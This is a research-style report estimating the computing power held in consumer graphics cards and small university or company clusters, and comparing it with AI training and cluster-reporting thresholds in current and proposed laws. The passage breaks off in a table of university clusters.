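# Untracked computing power in consumer GPUs and small institutional fleets

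## What is untracked compute, and what is it measured against?

Untracked compute is computing hardware that no regulator, registry or public dataset attributes to a known holder. Most of it is ordinary equipment, such as graphics cards in gaming PCs, engineers' workstations, clusters run by university departments, and a rack or two of servers at a small company. The most important chips in these machines are graphics processors (GPUs), because AI models are trained with the same kind of arithmetic used to draw video games. A consumer GPU, such as one in Nvidia's GeForce RTX line, is made for gaming or home use. A data-center GPU is made for servers and has larger, faster memory and fast links to other chips.

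Each of these holdings is small, and for most purposes nobody needs to count them. They matter for AI governance because several laws place duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of computation, and because some proposals for restricting AI development depend on governments knowing where the chips are. If someone could pool enough scattered machines into one run, that run might pass a legal threshold on hardware that no government knew about. Whether this is realistic depends mostly on the quantities involved.

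### Units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is a unit of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits it uses to hold each number. Training commonly uses 16 bits (FP16) or 8 bits (FP8). An H100, the Nvidia data-center chip that is the usual reference, runs about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so a speed is only meaningful when its precision is given. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, where a TFLOP is 10^12 FLOP. Any collection of chips whose rated FP16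 speeds add up to 9,890 TFLOP/s is then ten H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which are where gaming cards are weakest.

The rated speed is also a ceiling. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and utilization is the share of the rated speed that a training run actually obtains. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, one H100 running in FP16 for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) performs

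989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP would thus occupy about 2,600 H100s for 90 days, or half as many if it used FP8. The 50 percent figure applies to identical chips working side by side, and machines scattered over the internet would probably do worse.

### Why regulators count computing power

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is comparatively easy to define and measure, and a developer can estimate it in advance. It is also easier to limit because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier training needs thousands of them. European legislators reasoned similarly. A recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes cumulative training computation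 as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities.

Compute is a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. The clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate, and if the trend continued long enough, inspectors would have to watch ordinary consumer computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research into algorithms as well as hardware.

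The resulting rules set two kinds of threshold. A training threshold is a total number of FLOP above which the law places duties on a model's developer. It applies whatever hardware the developer used, including gaming cards, but enforcing it depends on the developer coming forward or somebody noticing. A cluster threshold is a size above which the owner of a group of connected chips must report or register it. This gives officials a list of places to look, but the list leaves out everything below the threshold.

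### The thresholds in force and proposed

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest training threshold now in law. According to the European Commission's page *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold or amend the number by delegated act. The copy of the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 in September 2026. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, an exclusion that would cover a good deal of university work.

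The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* take effect on January 1, 2027.

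Both state laws place their duties on developers, regardless of who owns the chips. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A volunteer project that passed 10^26 FLOP would mainly have to provide a transparency report when it released the model and report serious safety incidents. It might count as a developer in New York because the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. No court has ruled on whether strangers lending their graphics cards to a shared training run would fit that definition. The bill exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research on AI models, as well as the state's Empire AI consortium.

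None of these three laws has a cluster threshold. The United States briefly had one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covered any cluster of machines in a single data center with links of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power (Data Center Dynamics, *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*). The order did not specify a numerical precision, so the threshold works out to roughly 101,000 H100s in FP16 or half that in FP8. Because it applied only to machines in a single data center, it would not have covered scattered hardware, however much there was. The order has since been revoked, and AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy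 Development and Use*, lists it as defunct.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far stricter, and no state has adopted it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10^23, and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility and listed in a register that each state files. The definition of a cluster covers chips in the same place, chips with fast links between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together", which would include a pool of home computers.

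| Instrument | Status, October 2026 | Line | Size in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 for 90 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 for 90 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 for 90 days |
| Executive Order 14110, training | Revoked | 10^26 FLOP | 26,000 for 90 days |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Revoked | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 |
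| Scher and colleagues, ban | Proposed | 10^24 FLOP | 260 for 90 days |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | Proposed | 10^22 FLOP | 3 for 90 days |
| Scher and colleagues, clusters | Proposed | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |

(The H100 counts assume FP16 throughout, and 50 percent utilization for the training thresholds. The cluster lines refer to rated speed.)

The two cluster lines differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Scher and colleagues set theirs low to match their training thresholds. By their calculation, 16 H100s, the size of their cluster line, running in FP8 at 50 percent utilization would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. The low cluster line works as long as small holdings stay separate. Seventeen holdings of 16 H100s, working together as efficiently as if they shared a building, would reach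 10^24 FLOP in 90 days even in FP16.

The threshold could hardly be set much lower, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They call all these numbers guesses that need further study.

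### Three tests for untracked hardware

Whether a given machine counts as untracked depends on three things:

- whether anyone recorded its sale with the name of the final holder
- whether the holding exceeds a reporting line
- whether any public dataset lists it

A machine whose sale is recorded only in a supplier's invoices is untracked, because no regulator or registry has the record. It is still traceable, since an investigator with legal powers could use the invoice to find it later. Neither of the cluster thresholds above is in force, so the table below uses the proposed reporting line of 16 H100-equivalents to classify typical cases only.

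| Holding | Sale names the final holder? | Above 16 H100-equivalents? | In a public dataset? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming PC | Seldom, and resale breaks the trail | No | No | Untracked |
| Workstation | Often, on a private invoice | No | No | Untracked, often traceable |
| University cluster | Usually, in purchasing records | Some are | Some of the larger ones | Mixed |
| Small company's servers | Often, unless a reseller stands between | Some are | Rarely | Mostly untracked, often traceable |
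| Large data center | Yes | Yes | Usually | Tracked |

The smallest and largest systems in the table are the easiest to classify. A gaming PC meets none of the tests. A very large data center is hard to hide because its buildings and power draw reveal it, and the press has reported on many of them. Systems in between are harder to classify, and small differences in size can decide the result. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and would stay outside the proposed register, but if the same building held a third, the owner would have to declare all three. University clusters fall on both sides of that threshold, while all but the very largest installations would have fallen below the threshold in the executive order.

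### Why scattered hardware came to matter

Training a large model spreads the work over many chips, which must repeatedly combine their results. Special cabling makes this quick inside a data center, but over a home internet connection the chips would spend most of their time waiting. For years this was reason enough to ignore them. Low-communication training lets each node (one machine or site in the run) work alone for longer and exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut the data exchanged by as much as a factor of 500, potentially enough for typical internet speeds to handle. By mid-2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the nodes synchronized once every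 38 minutes. The models scored below others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues note that the startups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, usually because no single site can get enough electricity. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, members of a community contribute the hardware and no central entity coordinates them. The difference matters for the thresholds above because a distributed run has a developer on whom a law can place duties, and its sites tend to be large data centers that are easy to find. A fully decentralized run would have no such developer or sites, although Kryś and colleagues found that no project was fully decentralized by 2025.

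The distinction depends on who controls the run and does not determine what hardware it uses. A single buyer with several thousand gaming cards in rented warehouses would be doing distributed training on machines not listed in any register. Kryś and colleagues also describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers to avoid attention. The total FLOP and the legal duty would stay the same, but no single provider would see a workload large enough to report.

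Low-communication methods widen the range of hardware that can supply the computation a model needs, without reducing the amount needed. It therefore becomes important to know how much computing power is scattered across that hardware. Kryś and colleagues left estimating the largest possible decentralized run to future work, and called for a precise estimate of the computing power that someone could pool from consumer GPUs and from small and medium-sized clusters.

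## How much computing power do the world's gaming cards hold?

Nobody publishes a figure for the computing power of the world's gaming cards, but it can be estimated top-down, by multiplying world spending on graphics chips by the speed each dollar buys, or bottom-up, from the number of cards of each model in use and that model's speed. With data from 2026, the bottom-up method gives about 11 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit precision, and anything from 5 to 18 million is defensible. Data centers now hold more than that in AI chips, and their lead is growing fast.

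### The top-down estimate of 2023

The best-known top-down figure comes from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). It is a sum over past years:

capacity = Σ (dollars spent on GPUs that year × FLOP/s per dollar that year × share of that year's GPUs still working)

AI Impacts took its spending figures from consulting firms' estimates of the world GPU market from 2017 to 2022, and extended them backward by assuming slow growth before 2017. It estimated speed per dollar from a trend line that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had fitted in 2022 to a dataset of GPUs. It assumed that GPU lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about 98 percent still work after three years, half after six and 2 percent after nine.

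The result was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all GPUs, with a lower bound of 1.40 × 10^21 and an upper bound of 7.71 × 10^21. The lower bound uses a cautious assumption for every term, including a mean life of three years, the figure one study found for GPUs in a supercomputer. The upper bound uses a generous one for every term, including that every GPU sold since 2010 still exists. The range is therefore wider than it would be if the errors were independent. Google's AI chips, TPUs, added less than 1 percent to the total.

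Each term in the estimate has a weakness. The market reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts couldn't check what they covered. At least one seems to count graphics built into other chips, such as Apple's, which may not provide the same speed per dollar as graphics cards. AI Impacts calls its lifespan figures highly speculative because it found little data beyond anecdotes. In December 2024 it added a note that the speeds are probably maximums rather than typical.

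AI Impacts also checked its total against the training of PaLM, a Google language model. If the total is right, the training occupied about 0.01 percent of the world's capacity for 64 days. AI Impacts found this plausible, but the check is weak because 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent would have seemed plausible too.

The estimate also uses FP32 (32-bit) precision, while the H100-equivalents here use 16-bit precision. Nvidia's gaming cards since 2020 run the usual 16-bit training arithmetic at twice their FP32 speed, so a rough conversion doubles the total to 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 8 million H100-equivalents. That total covers every kind of GPU, in data centers as well as homes, and dates from when the AI chip boom had barely begun, so it is now useful mainly as a historical baseline.

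### How many cards are in use

The bottom-up method needs a count of cards. Jon Peddie Research (JPR), an analyst firm, estimates quarterly shipments of add-in boards, which are graphics cards that plug into a desktop PC. Its newest estimate is 11.2 million boards for the third quarter of 2026, and its estimate for all of 2025 is 44.8 million (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*).

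The free releases have often also included a forecast of the future installed base, but never the current figure. JPR sells its installed-base data in a $3,000 report.

| Quarter | Boards shipped (millions) | Forecast installed base (millions) | Forecast is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 | 119 | 2028 |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 | 163 | 2028 |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | 152 | 2029 |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 | 172 | 2028 (headline: 2029) |
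| Q1 2026 | 11.8 | 183 | 2029 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 193 | 2030 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | None in the release | |

These forecasts are a poor guide to today's stock. They rose from 119 million in Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) to 193 million in Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026), partly because the later forecast has a later end year. But the forecast for 2028 alone rose by 37 percent in the three quarters between the first report and Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025).

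The most likely reason is that sales beat expectations. JPR had predicted that shipments would shrink by 6 percent a year, but in the third quarter of 2025 they were 47.5 percent higher than a year earlier (Peddie, 2025, *Global add-in board market 8.8 billion in Q3’25*). In the next release, *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, Peddie said that memory prices and tariffs were "killing" the market. Shipments still reached 12.5 million boards in the second quarter of 2026.

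A safer method is to add up past shipments over the years a card stays in use. AI Impacts cites lifespans of about three years in data centers, five under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use, which can serve as low, central and high assumptions.

Shipments are known for eight of the last twenty quarters, including the first quarter of 2025, whose figure is inferred from the 27 percent rise that followed. Those eight quarters total 88 million boards. If the other twelve averaged 8.1 million each, the level of late 2024, the five-year total is 185 million. A JPR release reposted by TechPowerUp gives 12.7 million for the third quarter of 2021, just before the twenty quarters begin. If the missing quarters averaged 10.4 million, halfway between that figure and the late 2024 level, the total is 213 million. A reasonable central estimate is 200 million desktop cards.

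The total ranges from 120 million, with a three-year life and the lower filling, to 300 million, with a seven-year life and the higher filling.

JPR's forecasts fit the central case reasonably well. If shipments start at 44.8 million in 2025 and fall by 2.5 percent a year, as the Q2 2026 release projected, an installed base of 193 million in 2030 equals about four and a half years of sales. However, the boards JPR counts also go into workstations, servers, rendering farms and cryptocurrency mines as well as gaming PCs, and some shipped boards are still in warehouses.

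Laptop graphics chips are harder to count because JPR's free releases include them only in larger totals. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reports that 72.8 million PC GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, but most of them are small graphics units built into processors.

The number of laptop chips can be estimated in two rough ways. The first uses Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025), which forecast that 25 percent of PCs would have a discrete GPU, meaning a separate graphics chip with its own memory. A quarter of the 61.4 million PC processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026 is 15.4 million, and subtracting the desktop boards leaves about 4.2 million laptop chips. At that rate, five years of shipments would total about 83 million. The second uses the ratio of laptop to desktop chips among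 gamers in the survey described below, which gives 42 million. We use a central figure of 60 million, roughly midway between the two, but it could easily be wrong by half.

### How fast the cards are

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, publishes monthly results from a voluntary survey of users' hardware. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026) lists the thirty most common discrete GPUs from Valve's July 2026 survey, which together account for 59 percent of surveyed systems. The remaining systems have rarer cards or only integrated graphics.

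Each model then needs a speed. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and Nvidia's RTX cards have special units, called tensor cores, for that purpose. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s is the rate at which its tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers while adding up the products in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors from piling up over a long run. In this mode Nvidia's gaming cards since 2020 perform four operations per core per clock cycle, so their speed follows from the core count and clock speed that Nvidia publishes. For the RTX 5070:

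6,144 cores × 2.51 × 10^9 cycles per second × 4 ≈ 61.7 TFLOP/s.

About sixteen RTX 5070s thus equal one H100.

Advertised speeds can be badly misleading. Nvidia markets the RTX 5070 as delivering 988 "AI TOPS", almost exactly the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, but the RTX 5070 figure is sixteen times the speed that matters for this comparison. It counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Even the plain 16-bit rating on a gaming card is often for sums kept in 16 bits, which run twice as fast as sums kept in 32 bits.

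The table applies the stricter measure to the desktop cards in the July list. The last column shows each model's share of those cards' total computing power.

| Desktop card | Share of Steam systems | TFLOP/s, 16-bit | Cards per H100 | Part of computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 1.40% | 195 | 5 | 12.9% |
| RTX 5080 | 1.63% | 112.6 | 9 | 8.7% |
| Radeon RX 9060 XT | 0.76% | 103 | 10 | 3.7% |
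| RTX 5070 Ti | 1.78% | 87.9 | 11 | 7.4% |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 0.91% | 80.2 | 12 | 3.4% |
| RTX 4070 Super | 1.49% | 71.0 | 14 | 5.0% |
| RTX 5070 | 3.62% | 61.7 | 16 | 10.5% |
| RTX 3080 | 1.40% | 59.5 | 17 | 3.9% |
| RTX 4070 | 1.78% | 58.3 | 17 | 4.9% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.40% | 47.4 | 21 | 5.4% |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 2.36% | 44.1 | 22 | 4.9% |
| RTX 3070 Ti | 0.93% | 43.5 | 23 | 1.9% |
| RTX 3070 | 2.05% | 40.6 | 24 | 3.9% |
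| RTX 5060 | 3.03% | 38.4 | 26 | 5.5% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 2.17% | 32.4 | 31 | 3.3% |
| RTX 4060 | 3.63% | 30.2 | 33 | 5.2% |
| RTX 2060 | 1.71% | 25.8 | 38 | 2.1% |
| RTX 3060 | 3.88% | 25.5 | 39 | 4.7% |
| RTX 3050 | 3.22% | 18.2 | 54 | 2.8% |
| Six older models | 8.55% | Counted as 0 | – | 0% |

The six older models are the GTX 1650, GTX 1660 Super, GTX 1660 Ti, GTX 1060, GTX 1050 Ti and AMD's Radeon RX 6600. None has matrix units, and including their ordinary cores' computing power would add less than 3 percent. The two Radeon RX 9000 speeds are AMD's own ratings. The RTX 2060 belongs to an older generation with a different ratio of tensor cores to ordinary ones.

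The listed desktop cards average 43.5 TFLOP/s when weighted by their shares, or 0.044 of an H100. The list also has five laptop chips, including the RTX 4060 Laptop GPU, the second most common model overall. The laptop chips reach 24 to 40 TFLOP/s at the highest clock speeds Nvidia allows, with an average of about 30, but many laptops run them well below those speeds to save power and limit heat.

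The computing power is concentrated in the faster models. Cards rated above 60 TFLOP/s are 24 percent of the listed desktop cards and supply 52 percent of the computing power. The six older models and the RTX 2060, 3050, 3060 and 4060 are 43 percent of the cards and supply 15 percent of the computing power. Of 200 million desktop cards, some 48 million would hold half of the total, so a project looking for useful machines could ignore most of the cards.

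The list is missing the fastest gaming cards, Nvidia's RTX 5090 and RTX 4090, which run at about 210 and 165 TFLOP/s on this measure. Neither was in the 0.76 percent of systems needed to make the top thirty. If each had been just below that cutoff, together they would make up 3 percent of desktop cards and 12 percent of all desktop cards' computing power.

### The total in H100-equivalents

The central case multiplies the central counts by the average speeds. The low case uses the three-year lifespan, assumes laptops run at the bottom of their clock range, and excludes AMD's cards on the view that most training software is written for Nvidia's. The high case uses the seven-year lifespan and adds the RTX 4090 and 5090 at the largest shares consistent with the July list.

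| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop cards in use | 120 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| Average speed | 36 TFLOP/s | 44 TFLOP/s | 48 TFLOP/s |
| Laptop chips in use | 25 million | 60 million | 118 million |
| Average speed | 19 TFLOP/s | 30 TFLOP/s | 30 TFLOP/s |
| Desktop H100-equivalents | 4.4 million | 8.8 million | 14.5 million |
| Laptop H100-equivalents | 0.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.5 million |
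| Total H100-equivalents | 4.9 million | 10.6 million | 18.0 million |
| Total FLOP/s, 16-bit | 4.8 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 |

The central total is about a third higher than the 8 million H100-equivalents implied by AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023. The two are surprisingly close, given that the older figure includes data-center chips and predates three and a half years of faster cards. Some of that agreement must be luck, because either estimate could be off by a factor of two.

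On paper, the world's gaming cards hold far more computing power than it takes to reach the EU's training threshold, and no plausible correction to the count would change that. 2,600 H100s could reach the threshold in 90 days. The central total is roughly 4,000 times that number, and the low total is nearly 1,900 times. Memory, connections and the willingness of owners could shrink the usable part by much more than the factor of two between these totals.

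### How far the inputs can be trusted

The Steam survey seems to be the least reliable input, because its results can change sharply from month to month. In Valve's figures, the RTX 5070's share of systems fell from 9.42 percent in February 2026 to 3.62 percent in July. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) reported that it was back up to 5.86 percent in September. A month later, the card had lost first place to the RTX 3060, which dates from 2021.

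The swings in the Steam survey can't reflect real changes in hardware, because people don't replace millions of graphics cards in a month and then put the old ones back. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributes the October drop to a change in which regions took part. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) notes that the February and September peaks both coincided with large increases in users whose language was Simplified Chinese.

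Between the peaks, the card's share grew steadily. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025) reported a rise from 1.32 percent in July 2025 to 2.23 percent that November, and Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs Appear On Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) put it at 3.05 percent in December. The July 2026 figure of 3.62 percent fits this trend, which is a good reason to prefer that month's table to February's or September's.

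Valve's survey has also recorded some hardware incorrectly. Valve had already fixed faulty memory readings and errors with machines that have more than one GPU. Then, in November 2026, the share of systems with 16 GB of graphics memory fell by more than 9 percentage points. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) took this as a sign that new mainstream cards were spreading. TechPowerUp suspected another bug, which seems much more likely because the shares of individual models barely changed. Valve hasn't confirmed either explanation. The estimate above uses the model shares, not the memory figures.

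This noise has little effect on the total. Setting the RTX 5070's share to its February peak of 9.42 percent and leaving the other cards' shares unchanged raises the average desktop speed from 43.5 to 45.5 TFLOP/s, or less than 5 percent, because the card isn't much faster than the average.

Newer data have a similarly small effect. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam* lists November 2026 shares for eight models, including 3.91 percent for the RTX 5070 and 1.84 percent for the RTX 5080. With those, and TechPowerUp's 1.68 percent for the RX 9070 XT, the average is 45 TFLOP/s. (TechPowerUp gives the RTX 5070 only 3.68 percent for the same month, apparently because Valve publishes tables with different denominators. That cancels out here, since the average depends only on how common the cards are relative to each other.)

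A more serious problem is that the survey covers only Steam users who opt in, while the boards JPR counts also go to offices, workstations and machines that never run Steam. Applying the survey's mix of cards to all 200 million probably overstates the speed of cheap office cards and understates that of professional ones. The net effect of these errors is unknown.

Another weakness of the estimate is that it relies on a single figure from AMD for the RX 9070 XT, which accounts for an eighth of the listed desktop computing power. If the card ran at the speed of the RTX 5070 Ti, the average would fall to about 40 TFLOP/s.

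JPR's press releases also contain errors. The release for the second quarter of 2026 reports a 10 percent rise, but an increase from 11.8 to 12.5 million boards is 6 percent. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, gives year-over-year growth as 28.3 percent in one place and 8.3 percent in another. The larger figure fits the earlier shipment numbers. Two JPR reports released a week apart in November 2026 put the latest quarterly fall in desktop boards at 4 percent and 9.9 percent. These errors amount to a few percent of the stock, so the estimate still holds.

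The lifespan assumption matters far more. Moving from three years to seven more than doubles the number of cards, and no good survey covers how long people keep them. In the Steam table, models from before the RTX 30 series, which appeared in late 2020, still make up about 19 percent of the listed desktop cards. They include the GTX 1060 and 1050 Ti, which date from 2016. Some of these cards were sold late in their model's life, but three years looks too short as a typical lifespan for gamers' cards.

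However, a longer card life adds less computing power than the case table implies, because the extra cards are old and slow. The high case applies today's average speed to every card, so 18 million is best read as an upper limit.

### Gaming cards against AI chips

The research group Epoch AI uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips the main designers have sold. It converts them to H100-equivalents using ratios that mostly match the chips' relative 16-bit speeds. For example, an A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.315 of an H100. A few older Google chips would count for more if measured by 16-bit speed, but there are too few of them to affect the comparison.

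In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* raised the estimate to roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, with about 16 million running, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. Even with the higher sales estimate, the gaming stock of around 10 million H100-equivalents was about a third of the combined total for gaming cards and AI chips.

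Three years earlier, by contrast, nearly all of the world's GPU computing power was outside the AI-chip market. Epoch's sales table adds up to only about 400,000 H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to March 2023. The table leaves out earlier sales and some makers, but the 8 million implied by AI Impacts' estimate for March 2023 is about twenty times as large.

Epoch finds that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). If that pace held after 2025, the cumulative total would have reached about 49 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and the gaming stock would be less than a fifth of the whole. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with JPR's count of data-center GPU shipments, which rose 29 percent in three months to 3.75 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch counts each of Nvidia's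 B200 and B300 chips as 2.5 H100s. If all of JPR's data-center GPUs were that fast, which is probably generous, one quarter's shipments would come to over 9 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the entire gaming stock.

Gaming cards add far less computing power. The 11.2 million boards shipped in the same quarter would amount to 0.7 million H100-equivalents if the average board matched an RTX 5070, and some of them only replace older cards. JPR expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, 25% below 2025. If cards last five years, roughly 190 million desktop cards would then be in use, slightly fewer than today, and their total computing power would grow only as faster models replaced slower ones.

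Peddie attributes the latest drop to the price of memory, which rose as AI demand absorbed the supply and made cards too expensive for many gamers. The same demand that fills data centers is therefore slowing the growth of the consumer stock. Gaming cards hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power as a result, but the amount they hold is still rising slowly, and that amount is what matters for a training threshold fixed in FLOP.

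### Machines owned and machines running

All of these figures count machines that exist, and far fewer are running at any moment. A claim by Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, shows how easily people can confuse the two. Commenting on a deal in which AMD would supply Meta with up to 6 gigawatts of AI computing, Sweeney said that players of Epic's Fortnite had 30 gigawatts. Zuhair, who reported the claim in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, explained that this figure is a total for the whole player base, not a measure of what runs at once.

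Fortnite has about 650 million registered accounts and 110 to 120 million monthly players. The 30-gigawatt claim evidently refers to the monthly players, with all their machines running under load at the same time. That comes to about 260 watts per player, which is reasonable for a gaming PC under load. The same total spread across all registered accounts would be 46 watts each, too little for most gaming PCs.

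That never happens. If, for illustration, the average monthly player spent an hour a day in the game, about 5 million machines would be running it at a typical moment and would together draw a little over 1 gigawatt.

Measuring gaming hardware in gigawatts also overstates its computing power. Epoch's 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An RTX 5070 draws up to 250 watts, so 30 gigawatts would power 120 million of them, ignoring the rest of each PC. That many cards would amount to 7.5 million H100-equivalents, which is half of Epoch's total for about three times the electricity. The real figure for Fortnite's players must be lower still, because many use consoles or slower cards.

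Hours of play are a poor measure of the computing power available for a training run, because a card rendering a game has little to spare. The useful hours are those when the PC is on and its owner isn't playing, including overnight if the owner is willing to leave it running. Neither JPR's shipment data nor Valve's survey records those hours.

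## What do universities and small companies hold, and who can see it?

Universities, research institutes, design studios and small cloud companies own computing systems that are larger than a gaming PC but much smaller than Google's or Microsoft's data centers. The largest university cluster in the United States has the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, and most have far less. For small companies, the evidence supports only a loose upper limit on what they own. About a quarter of Nvidia's AI chips, or some 3 million H100-equivalents, don't belong to any large buyer that researchers can identify, and small companies own an unknown share of those.

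### What university clusters hold

Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, is the largest academic machine in the United States. UT Austin (2025) announced that it had acquired more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, the Nvidia generation after the H100, and expected Horizon to go online in 2026. *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026) describes 2,000 GPU nodes with two of these chips each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts this version of the chip as 2.53 H100s, which makes Horizon equivalent to about 10,100 H100s.

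The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which runs Horizon, gives a figure twice as high. Its *NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation’s Leading Scientists* (2025) puts the machine's 16-bit speed at 20 exaflops, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would equal 20,200 H100s. TACC's figure probably relies on the same skipping of zeros that inflates the advertised speeds of gaming cards.

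The University of Florida (2025) spent $33 million on a new AI system for its cluster, HiPerGator. The system has 63 servers with eight B200s each, or 504 GPUs. The university also lists 600 L4 and 32 L40 cards in the cluster, but these are much slower and add only about 80 H100-equivalents.

*Kempner AI Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, lists 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 A100s and 192 RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, and an RTX PRO 6000 has about half that speed, so the total is around 950 H100-equivalents. The institute advertises 1.8 exaflops, again about twice the sum of the chips' ordinary ratings.

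Departments and research centers buy on a smaller scale. UT Austin describes a system of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs for its Center for Generative AI. The center was doubling its capacity to more than 1,000 GPUs of all types, according to the university's *UT Doubles Size of One of World’s Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs*.

| Cluster | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Share of the 10^20 line | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
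| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon, UT Austin | 4,000 | 10,100 | 10% | 23 |
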